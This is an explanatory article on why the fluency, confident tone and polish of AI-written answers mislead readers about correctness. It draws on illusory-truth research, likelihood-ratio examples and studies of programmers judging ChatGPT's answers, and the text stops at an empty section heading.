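# Fluency and polish of AI output as a misleading cue of correctness

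## Why text that is easy to read seems true

AI systems such as chatbots write answers, reports and computer programs that usually look finished whether or not they are right. Readers tend to take this polish, meaning correct grammar, a confident tone, orderly formatting and apparent completeness, as a sign that the content is correct. Polish is a surface cue, a feature of presentation that readers use to judge content without checking it. Readers relied on surface cues long before chatbots existed, and since the 1970s psychologists have run experiments on one part of this habit, the tendency to believe what is easy to take in.

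Suppose a saver asks two AI systems what $10,000 will grow to in five years at 6% annual interest, compounded monthly. One reply has a short heading, three numbered steps and a total of $13,000 in bold. The other gives a total of maybe $13,000, because 6% a year for five years is 30%, but adds that monthly compounding might change that. Both totals wrongly leave out the interest earned on earlier interest, and the correct figure is about $13,489. A saver in a hurry will probably copy down the tidy answer but double-check the hesitant one.

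The two answers differ in several components of polish, which may not all affect the saver in the same way. Good grammar and orderly formatting make an answer easier to take in. A confident tone implies that the writer knows, and a flat statement like "the total is $13,000" has that tone even without a word like "certainly". An answer that looks complete doesn't prompt the saver to ask what is missing. The hedge in the halting answer is useful information as well as a matter of style, because it happens to point to the step that went wrong. Research on reading ease applies directly to grammar and formatting, but only by extension to tone and completeness.

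### Three uses of the word "fluency"

"Fluent text" is text that reads like the work of a competent writer of the language. "Processing fluency" is the ease a person feels when reading or otherwise taking something in. It depends on the reader, so a paragraph can feel easy to a chemist but not to a lawyer. "AI fluency", a term from training courses, means skill at using AI tools and is unrelated to both.

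Fluent text usually produces processing fluency, but not always. A paragraph full of needlessly long words can be grammatical, confident and impressive, yet slow to read. Ornate prose is therefore a poor example of what the fluency experiments measure. If it persuades, it must do so in some other way, such as by seeming learned. Even small choices of wording affect how easily people process text. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) found that people processed large numbers faster and more accurately after a lower bound, such as "more than", and small numbers after an upper bound, such as "less than". These are the more common pairings. People also judged claims with these pairings true more often, though Zhang and Schwarz allow that something other than ease may explain this result.

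### How ease turns into belief

The process begins when a reader notices, if only faintly, that a statement takes less effort to read than others. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) name three sources of this ease. The reader may have encountered the statement before, may have absorbed the kind of structure it follows, or may be responding to features such as strong contrast or rhyme. Of these, structure looks closest to good grammar in an AI answer. In one experiment they describe, people studied strings of letters that followed the rules of an invented grammar, then watched other strings emerge slowly from behind a black mask. They identified strings that obeyed the rules sooner than those that broke them.

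People sense how easy a text is to read overall but are often bad at working out why, so they can mistake ease that comes from the presentation for a quality of the claim. For example, people rated the rhyming "Birds of a feather flock together" as truer than a version ending in "conjointly", although the two mean the same thing.

People then interpret this ease as familiarity or truth, depending partly on how easy they expected the text to be. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams in which people read real words, pronounceable nonsense such as HENSION and awkward nonsense such as STOFWUS, and later said which items they had seen before. Real words were the easiest to read, but people most often mistook new items like HENSION for ones they had seen. People expect real words to be easy to read, but when nonsense is unexpectedly easy, they attribute the ease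 to having seen it before. People seem to learn to treat familiar things as true because familiarity and truth tend to go together in daily life.

Finally, a reader who already feels that an answer is right has less reason to spend effort on it, so checking stops early. This is the least secure part of the account. Its direct support comes largely from experiments on hard-to-read fonts and reasoning, whose results are disputed. The truth experiments mostly used trivia that participants were unlikely to know, so there was little for them to check. Such experiments measure which way people lean when they are uncertain, whereas a saver with a calculator can check the answer.

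### Colour contrast and truth

The best-known test of reading ease without repetition is *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), which tested whether the colour of the letters affects belief in a statement. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half naming well-known cities and half naming obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out well against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. Students judged the statements in the less visible colours true at chance level, and those in the highly visible colours true significantly more often than chance.

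The shift was small, about d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

Later work makes the colour effect look even weaker compared with the effects of other kinds of ease. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied both repetition and contrast. Participants first read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. They then saw 56 statements in either strong or weak contrast. Half were new, and half were paraphrases that kept the meaning of the earlier statements but changed most of the words. For example, a statement that Gulliver's second journey led to Brobdingnag was reworded to say that Brobdingnag was the second place he went to. One group rated the truth of the statements on a six-point scale, and another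 rated how pretty they looked.

| | Average rating, weak contrast | Average rating, strong contrast | Average rating, new content | Average rating, repeated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 4.26 | 4.36 | 4.09 | 4.52 |
| Truth, second experiment | 4.08 | 4.32 | 3.79 | 4.61 |
| Beauty, first experiment | 3.44 | 4.44 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

In the second experiment, participants saw each statement for five seconds and learned only afterwards whether to rate its truth or its appearance. The pattern held, so it does not depend on people ignoring the content when they expect to rate appearance. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question, relying mostly on ease of seeing to judge beauty and ease of understanding to judge truth. If that carries over to AI answers, clean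 layout should do more to make an answer look good than to make it seem true, and familiar ideas in clear sentences should be more persuasive than layout.

*Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that failed to replicate the effect of colour contrast on truth ratings. The studies included sudden switches from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements, which an earlier experiment had found especially persuasive. Neither contrast nor surprise changed the truth ratings, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which shows that the colours had made reading easier. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Colour-contrast studies are therefore a weak basis for arguing that AI text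 misleads people because it is easy to read.

### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

The evidence that repetition makes statements seem true is stronger. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported the original result in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). On three occasions two weeks apart, students rated how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Twenty statements appeared each time and the others were new. On a seven-point scale, average ratings for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while those for the others did not change. Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements.

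People may believe a repeated claim because they remember hearing it and count that as support from a second source, an explanation that does not involve ease. Begg and colleagues tested this in 1992 by telling participants that everything in a man's voice was true and everything in a woman's voice was false, or the reverse. Reber and Unkelbach report that participants rated even statements they had heard in the "false" voice as truer than statements they had never heard. Participants had forgotten which voice they heard, but the statements still felt familiar.

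The first meta-analysis of the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer, pooled the results of 51 studies published up to 2006 (Dechêne and colleagues, 2010). The effect was about 0.39 when ratings of the same statement were compared before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when repeated statements were compared with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found signs that small studies with weak or negative results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for that, it put the effect at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Most of the studies had no plan registered in advance, but those with the lowest risk of bias did not give reliably different results. The effect is real but modest, and it varies a good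 deal between studies.

In their comparisons, the effect did not depend reliably on whether the statement was true. It was at least as large when studies repeated only the gist of a statement as when they repeated it word for word, although only 16 of the 366 measurements came from gist repetition. A chatbot's wording is usually new to its reader, but much of the content may be familiar. An answer that restates a common misconception in new words should therefore seem truer than one that makes a novel mistake.

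Psychologists disagree about whether ease of processing is what makes a statement seem true. The referential theory holds instead that a statement seems true when it fits a coherent set of connections in memory. Its supporters point out that after reading that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera, people process the sentence "*Falstaff* was the last opera of Verdi" more quickly but believe it less. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times combine the ease of seeing a sentence with the ease of fitting its meaning to what one knows, and that only the latter should matter for truth. This reply saves the fluency account but makes it very similar to the referential theory. The difference matters little in practice for a reader of AI output, since on either account a wrong statement can gain credibility by fitting easily with what the reader has encountered before.

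Researchers disagree more sharply about whether people judge a statement first by what they know or by how easy it is to process. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more likely to believe that a sari is a short plaid skirt worn by Scots, even when they could name the kilt if asked. They proposed that people use their knowledge only when ease gives no clear answer. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this account. The earlier data fitted both models about equally well, and two new experiments with 324 participants favoured the model in which knowledge comes first. That would help experts reading in their own field, but not people who ask an AI system because they do not know the answer.

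### What weakens or reverses the effect

If easy text persuades because readers mistake the source of the ease, showing them the source should make the text less persuasive. Some evidence fits this prediction. People asked which of two cities is larger tend to pick the one they recognise, but Reber and Unkelbach cite work showing that they discount recognition when they know it comes from something other than size, as with Chernobyl and its nuclear accident. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2017), in *Asking simultaneously about truth and familiarity may disrupt truth effects*, applied the same reasoning to repeated statements by varying how obvious it was to participants that a statement felt familiar because they had already seen it.

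Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of repetition between studies that warned participants that some statements might be false and studies that did not, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgement. What participants did during the first reading made more difference. When they had to judge the truth of each statement, the later effect of repetition was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they only read or listened. Judging truth probably brings relevant knowledge to mind before people rely on how easy the statement feels. However, the protection seems to fade after about two days, and the evidence for it comes from comparisons between studies that also differed in other ways.

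Training can reverse the effect. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) first showed participants statements that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. Some participants always saw the true statements in strong contrast and the false ones in weak contrast, while others saw the opposite. When everyone then judged obscure statements, those who had learned to associate easy reading with falsehood believed the hard-to-read statements more. In a further experiment, training with colours also affected how participants responded to the ease that comes from repetition, making them less inclined to believe statements they had seen before.

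That spread has a limit, which matters for anyone hoping to teach people to distrust polish. In a later experiment by Silva and colleagues, which Vogel and colleagues describe, participants had the same reversed training but then judged statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. They applied the lesson only to contrast and still treated repeated statements as truer. By analogy, a reader who has learned to be wary of neat bullet points might trust familiar phrasing as much as before.

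### The easiness effect

Simple writing can affect how much readers trust their own judgement, as well as whether they believe a single statement. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read either popular science articles or articles with more scientific detail. Readers of the popular versions were more confident in their own judgement of the claims and more willing to trust it over that of experts, which Scharrer's team call the easiness effect. Telling readers beforehand that the topic was complex and controversial reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

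Readers of easy text can also misjudge their own knowledge. Someone who easily follows a simple explanation of a medical treatment may conclude that the subject is simple and that no specialist is needed to judge it. They may understand every sentence correctly but misjudge how much the explanation leaves out. Popular articles also tend to present findings as settled where research papers present them as probabilities, so part of the overconfidence may come from the text's assertiveness (how certain it sounds, regardless of its accuracy) rather than its ease. Clear, short explanations that AI systems write for beginners are likewise both easy to read and assertive.

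### When trusting ease is reasonable

Treating ease as a sign of truth can be reasonable, because ease is informative when it depends on something that also depends on the truth. Large cities appear in the news more often than small ones, so people recognise their names more readily. German students, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. Reber and Unkelbach report that Hertwig and colleagues (2008) extended the idea from recognition to ease, showing that processing fluency influences people's estimates of the populations of cities they do know.

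Reber and Unkelbach make the same case for truth, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With P(true | easy) for the probability that a statement is true given that it feels easy:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that seeing or hearing a statement makes it easier by the same amount whether it is true or false. The two P(easy) terms then cancel, so P(true | easy) equals P(true), the share of those statements that are true. If that share is above one half, believing what feels easy is right more often than guessing. Suppose that 90 of 100 familiar statements are true, and that a person accepts 60% of them, close to the rate in one experiment, regardless of which are true. That person accepts 54 true statements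 and rejects 4 false ones, and so is right about 58 of the 100.

The result is a weaker defence of ease than it first appears. On these assumptions, ease does nothing to separate true from false among familiar statements. The person does better than chance only because most of what people hear is true, and would have scored 90 by accepting everything. Ease is useful for separating statements that people actually make from the endless false ones that nobody makes. A reviewer of the paper worked through that wider case. If one possible statement in 1,000 is true, and a third of true statements but only one in 1,000 false ones feel easy, then an easy statement has about a one in four chance of being true. It is 250 times more likely to be true than a possible statement picked at random, but it is still probably false.

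Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to think that truth and ease of reading are correlated outside the laboratory. One is that speakers mostly say what they believe. Another is that a fact such as the height of the Great Pyramid has one true value and many possible wrong ones, so people should encounter the true figure more often, unless a particular error has become widespread. This second reason depends on figures circulating among people over time, so it does not help readers judge a figure that a chatbot has just produced, when the sentence would read just as smoothly with a different number. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false, but the difference disappears when they do not know which are true.

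## How much polish says about correctness

Polish is evidence of correctness only if correct outputs are polished more often than wrong ones. The reasons for trusting what is easy to process in everyday life do not show whether this is true of AI output, but someone who reads many AI-written reports can measure it directly if a sample of them is checked for correctness.

### Estimating what polish is worth

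The measurement takes two separate judgements of each report in the sample. One person checks whether the report is correct, and another, who does not know the result, records whether it looks polished. The likelihood ratio is the share of correct reports that look polished divided by the share of wrong reports that do. At a ratio of 1, polish carries no information about correctness, and below 1 it counts against a report. To use the ratio, a reader also needs to know how often reports are correct in general:

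odds that a polished report is correct = odds that any report is correct × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, a firm buys research reports from human analysts, and 80 of every 100 are correct, which is odds of 4 to 1. Careful analysts tend to get things right and to write well, so 60% of correct reports are polished but only 20% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds that a polished report is correct are 12 to 1, or about 92%. The analysts then start using an AI writing tool that makes nearly every report polished but leaves the research unchanged.

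| | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, before the tool | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| Rough, before the tool | 32 | 16 | 67% |
| Polished, after the tool | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A reader who still relies on the old ratio expects about 8 in 100 polished reports to be wrong, but 20 are. The reports are no less accurate overall, but the reader can no longer use polish to judge which ones are more likely to be wrong. Roughness used to be a useful warning because one in three rough reports was wrong, and the reader has lost that too.

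The ratio would also fall to 1 if half of the correct reports and half of the wrong ones were polished, so reports can vary widely in polish even when polish is no guide to correctness. Roughness can remain a warning sign even when it is rare. If 99% of correct reports and 97% of wrong ones are polished, a polished report is correct 80% of the time and a rough one only 57%. But only about 14 reports in 1,000 are rough, so the warning seldom helps.

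The 20% figure from the firm's first 100 reports is a crude estimate because it rests on only 20 wrong reports, 4 of which were polished. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, which puts the ratio between about 1.4 and 7.4. To get a better estimate, an evaluator mainly needs a sample with more wrong reports, and should measure again when the writers, the tool or the type of task changes.

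### Why a language model's wrong answers look like its right ones

A language model learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, and builds an answer out of likely continuations. Grammar, tone and layout follow patterns that recur throughout that text, so the model has many examples of them, but a particular fact may appear only once or never. "She was born on 3 March" and "She was born on 9 October" are equally good sentences, and their form doesn't show which date is right.

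*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats valid answers and errors as two parts of a single set of plausible strings of text. It shows formally that ordinary training would lead a model to produce some of the errors even if every statement in its training text were true. In one example, three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

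Someone who learns to write like a physicist usually learns some physics too, so readers have some reason to believe a person who sounds like a physicist. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), calls this inference an appeal to plausibility of style. He argues that it is unreliable for chatbots because their training gives them an expert's style whether or not the content is right. He was writing about the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, which he thought had no model of anything except discourse. Newer systems get far more physics right, but his point about style still applies because their remaining errors can be as well written as before.

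Existing data give a likelihood ratio for one component of polish, a confident tone. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each question had a complete version and one without its main subject, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Two raters marked whether each answer was correct and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think".

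Hedges were absent from 88.9% of the correct answers and 75.3% of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for an unhedged answer. Roughly 44% of all answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones, so a reader learned very little from a confident tone. Hedges were more informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but only about one in six answers was hedged.

The problem is clearest with the incomplete questions. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were in effect guessing who "this chief" was, and 52% of these answers were wrong, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet Sadi and colleagues found no reliable increase in hedging among the wrong answers, and only 27 of 471 answers mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The instruction to answer "accurately and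 concisely" may have discouraged hedges, and stronger systems may do better. The ratio also covers only tone, so grammar and layout could be better or worse signs of correctness.

### When polish took effort

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly act can reveal a quality that observers can't see. His best-known example is education, which employers can use to judge ability if able people find it easier to get. The same reasoning applies to writing. Suppose a polished job application improves an applicant's prospects by $10, and polishing it costs a capable applicant $5 of time and a less capable one $15. Only the capable applicant will polish it, so employers can use polish to judge ability even if they don't care about prose.

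Polish signals an applicant's ability because less capable applicants find it harder to produce. If anyone could buy it for $5, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it. Economists call it a separating equilibrium when capable and less capable people behave differently, and a pooling equilibrium when they behave alike. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that generative AI has moved writing from separation to pooling by making articulate prose almost effortless. A chatbot's own answers are a simpler case, because it can produce a polished wrong answer as easily as a polished right one.

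Polish has always been imperfect evidence of correctness in human writing. People can write fluently about a subject they barely understand, and a good researcher may write awkwardly in a second language.

### Three data sets on writing and quality

Three large studies compare writing produced with and without AI tools, or before and after such tools became common, but none of them measures correctness. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers researchers post online, usually before peer review. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies job proposals on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short online tasks. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies cover letters on the same platform.

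| Study | Feature of the writing | Measure of quality | Link without AI tools or before them | Link with AI tools or after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Complex prose | Publication, or reviewers' scores | Positive | Negative |
| Galdin and Silbert | Mainly how well a proposal fits the job | Job completed with a five-star rating | Positive | None detected |
| Cui and colleagues | Distinctive words shared with the job post | Callback or offer from the client | Positive | About half as strong for callbacks, none detected for offers |

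To find papers written with AI help, Kusumegi's team compared the wording of abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They then scored the writing in about 264,000 preprints from 2023 onwards, counting longer sentences and longer words as more complex. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The team found the same reversal when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. They also found it in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

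This result concerns learned-sounding prose, which is often harder to read, so it is not a test of processing fluency. Publication also reflects referees' opinions, and referees can accept wrong results or reject sound ones. If some referees recognised AI-style prose and marked papers down for it, the reversal would appear even where the research was no worse. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their detector was applied only to abstracts, and it probably misses authors who edited the AI text heavily.

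Before AI, polished English probably reflected the author's first language as well as careful research, so there is less reason to regret losing it as a signal. In the same study, researchers who began using AI went on to post 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who had not, depending on the repository. The increase reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

Galdin and Silbert come closest to measuring the quality of the work itself. They collected about 2.7 million proposals for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and used an AI model to score proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, covered how well the proposal was tailored to the job, such as whether the worker had understood the particular task. The other four were relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Before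 the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a hired worker was 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with five stars for each extra point their proposal scored. For proposals from late March 2024 onwards, the difference per point was zero, give or take half a percentage point.

The time that workers spent on their proposals helps explain the change. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer reading the job post and writing tended to produce higher-scoring proposals and were more likely to do the job well. In 2024, time spent still predicted good work almost as strongly. But among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower, so clients could no longer recognise careful workers from the text. Scores were also more spread out than before, so this didn't happen because all proposals had become alike. The same is true in the case above, where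 half of all reports are polished and polish is still worthless as a cue of correctness.

Grammar and tone may have mattered less to clients than one would expect. Galdin and Silbert found that, even before ChatGPT, clients would pay reliably more for tailored proposals but not for high scores on the four general criteria. Their result is therefore mostly about apparent attention to the task, which is closer to completeness than to neat writing. The outcome, a five-star rating, shows only that the client was satisfied, and a client who cannot read code may not notice a fault in it. Also, only hired workers receive ratings.

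To estimate the harm from losing the signal, the two economists simulated a market in which clients learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed shifts of this size in actual hiring.

Cui and colleagues measured how clients reacted. In April 2023, the platform gave workers on certain paid plans a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. The data cover 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs between January and September of that year. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are), and workers who had previously sent generic letters benefited most from access to it.

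After the tool's release, the link between how tailored a letter was and whether the client messaged the applicant weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, which suggests that clients had become wary of tailored letters in general. Clients who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for newcomers.

A callback reflects what a client believed about a worker, and the belief may be wrong. Comparing the two Freelancer.com studies suggests that clients adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a proposal scoring one standard deviation higher used to help an applicant as much as lowering the price by $26, and that in 2024 it still helped as much as lowering it by about $15, although the score no longer predicted the result. Clients may have had other reasons to like a tailored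 proposal. If not, they were making a milder version of the mistake in the invented example by relying on an outdated ratio.

### Where polish may still be informative

Polish can help readers tell strong AI systems from weak ones even if it doesn't help them tell any single system's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a reader gets 50 answers from each of two systems without knowing which system wrote which. The stronger system is right 90% of the time, and 90% of its answers are polished. The weaker one is right 50% of the time, and 40% of its answers are polished. Within each system, polish is equally common in right and wrong answers. Across all 100 answers, however, 78% of the polished ones are correct, compared with 56% of the rough ones, and a right answer is about 1.5 times as likely to be polished as a wrong one (the likelihood ratio).

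In this example, polish adds no information once the reader knows which system wrote an answer, and the system's record is the better guide. Polish also stops being a useful cue if weak systems learn to write as well as strong ones. A confident tone may not be a useful cue even now. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, the three models that left at least 80% of their wrong answers unhedged were wrong on 40% to 42% of the complete questions. The two that hedged more of their errors were wrong on 35% and 39%. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that systems that sound more confident are more accurate.

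An answer that looks complete sometimes is complete. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of people's votes between chatbot answers in French, examines formatting separately from length because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Showing each step of a calculation also lets the reader check it. In the savings example, three numbered steps would help a reader who looked at them and saw that the interest was not compounded.

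AI can also polish content that a person has already worked out. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with a background in machine learning or related work three kinds of research abstract: the human-written original, an AI-edited version of it, and one that an AI model wrote from the full paper. Readers rated the edited versions best and the fully AI-written ones worst. They judged quality and trustworthiness and did not check the papers, but the result is a reminder that readers can't tell from polish how much of the thinking a person did.

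### Discounting text that looks AI-written

Some readers now find polish suspicious. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the signs people mention when they identify real texts as AI-written. These include bold type, em dashes, title case, lists and groups of three, as well as faults such as strangely formatted citations. At work, some colleagues see stock AI phrasing as a sign that nobody reviewed the text.

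Labels can lower trust in accurate text as well. Zhang's team cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which people judged news headlines less accurate when they carried an AI label, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. They call this loss of trust the transparency penalty. Akpinar and colleagues review other studies with similar results, including one in which participants preferred AI-written answers until they learned their source.

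Distrust of this kind does not make readers better at finding errors. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 81 participants who saw summaries with no label or other signal rated fabricated ones 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. If readers cannot tell true from fabricated text, a label that lowers every rating equally does not help them do so. They will reject more wrong outputs, but their false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs they mark as incorrect, will also rise.

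Readers who suspect AI use because of a text's style are also often wrong. Readers in Akpinar's study were confident in their guesses about which abstracts involved AI, but they could not reliably tell. Their beliefs about an abstract's origin also affected how they rated it. A writer who likes em dashes may be marked down for using AI even if they didn't use it.

Readers are justified in discounting text that looks AI-written if such text is wrong more often than other text, which again depends on the likelihood ratio. The reason for the suspicion also matters. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reviews on an online marketplace, found that reviewers who suspected AI authorship also complained more about shallow content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78). Many of these reviewers seem to have noticed that a book was unhelpful and then concluded that AI wrote it. They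 had at least judged the content, unlike a reader who rejects a text because of its punctuation.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

When writing becomes less informative, people rely more on other signals. On Freelancer.com, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the cover-letter tool arrived. Past work is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it makes getting started harder for newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues see a similar danger in science, where editors who can no longer use prose as a rough filter may pay more attention to an author's pedigree and institution.

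AI tools can now do much of the research in theoretical computer science, as well as the writing. Feige observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that work done almost entirely by AI is becoming more common, at a quality comparable to papers at the field's major conferences. He argues that conferences, journals and repositories should re-examine their roles and change their policies in response.

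One possible change is to ask for a video of an author explaining the work. This would bring back the difference in effort that Spence's signaling model depends on, because explaining a proof is fairly easy for someone who understands it and hard for someone who does not, at least until AI tools make a convincing talk as easy to produce as a convincing paper. A limit on the number of papers per author would also make each submission use up one of that author's limited slots.

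Such a video would be better evidence that an author understands a proof than that the proof is right, since a person can clearly and sincerely explain an argument that has a gap. Publishing submissions under their authors' names might help more with correctness, because authors who sent in a wrong proof would risk their reputations.

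## How people treat polished AI output in practice

Polish is a poor guide to whether an AI answer is correct, so it matters whether readers check the content. Researchers have watched programmers judge answers, searched chat logs for signs of checking, compared AI agents' reports with records of what the agents did, and asked people about their habits. Almost all of these studies leave the style of the AI output unchanged, so they can show that readers miss errors, but not how many they miss because of polish. Measuring that requires experiments that vary the style and keep the content the same.

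### Programmers judging ChatGPT's answers

The best-known evidence comes from programming. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared each reply with the accepted human answer and with documentation, and found errors in 52% of the replies and unnecessary material in 77%.

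They also judged 65% of the answers comprehensive, meaning they addressed every part of the question and offered a complete solution. At least 17% of the answers were therefore both comprehensive and wrong. The faulty code usually looked like proper code, too. Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, while 48% were faulty logic and 39% were wrong uses of existing software functions. One programmer asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and finding the file on the computer, but the page only needed an identifier on its upload field.

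For a separate set of 2,000 questions, the team used word-counting software to compare the language of ChatGPT's answers and human ones. ChatGPT used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often and fillers such as "I mean" 83% less often. It used words such as "because" 24% more often. Words of certainty, such as "always", were about equally common in both. ChatGPT seems to have sounded more assured mainly because it left out signs of doubt. It also warned less often about the risks of a solution.

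The team then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge answers to up to eight of the 517 questions. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer in random order, with the same fonts and code styling. They rated both, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could search the web and run code, but could not look on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant worked for 20 minutes, and together they judged 56 pairs, or about four minutes per pair.

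ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong.

Participants in the study preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time, although people sometimes retell the finding as programmers preferring ChatGPT's wrong answers to correct human ones. Participants also rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT), more concise and more useful. ChatGPT matched the human answers only on comprehensiveness.

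In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 participants said they had believed wrong answers because of ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the team found no reliable link between knowing the topic and missing errors. Two said they had trusted ChatGPT because it could imitate human answers. Participants often missed errors when finding them required running code or reading long documentation.

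Participants gave more mixed reasons for preferring an answer. Ten said correctness mattered most. Six mentioned language, but two of them preferred the casual style of the human answers to ChatGPT's polite, structured style.

These explanations are weak evidence that polish misleads readers. The participants were explaining mistakes they had just learned about, and may not have known what had misled them. ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in length, tone and content all at once. Participants guessed the source correctly 81% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

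### What the percentages count

The study's percentages are shares of different things, so multiplying them together makes no sense. Kabir and colleagues give only percentages for the user study, and the counts in this table are the smallest that match those percentages.

| Result | Share of what | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 52% wrong | ChatGPT's answers to the sampled questions | About 269 of 517 |
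| 39% missed | Participants' judgements of wrong answers | 24 of 61 |
| 35% preferred ChatGPT | Choices between two answers | 19.5 of 56 |
| 77% wrong | ChatGPT answers that participants preferred | 17 of 22 |

The study probably counted a tie as half a choice, which would explain the 19.5. Participants saw only 56 ChatGPT answers, some of them correct, so the 61 judgements of wrong answers can't be one per answer, perhaps because some answers contained several errors that were judged separately.

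Most of the ChatGPT answers in the user study were wrong, so the 77% is less alarming than it sounds. If participants had chosen ChatGPT answers at random, about 62% of their choices, or 14 of 22, would have been wrong. The difference between that and the actual 17 could easily be chance. Participants who preferred ChatGPT's answer were apparently not good at picking its correct ones, but the data don't show that they favored its wrong ones.

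The 39% is also a rough figure. With 24 misses in 61 judgements, the true rate could plausibly be between 28% and 52%, and the uncertainty is larger still because only 12 people judged answers to eight questions. The study also doesn't report a false alarm rate, which is how often participants marked correct answers as wrong, so we can't tell how well they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Someone who marked 61% of all answers as wrong without reading them would be expected to catch about as many errors.

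### How coding models have changed

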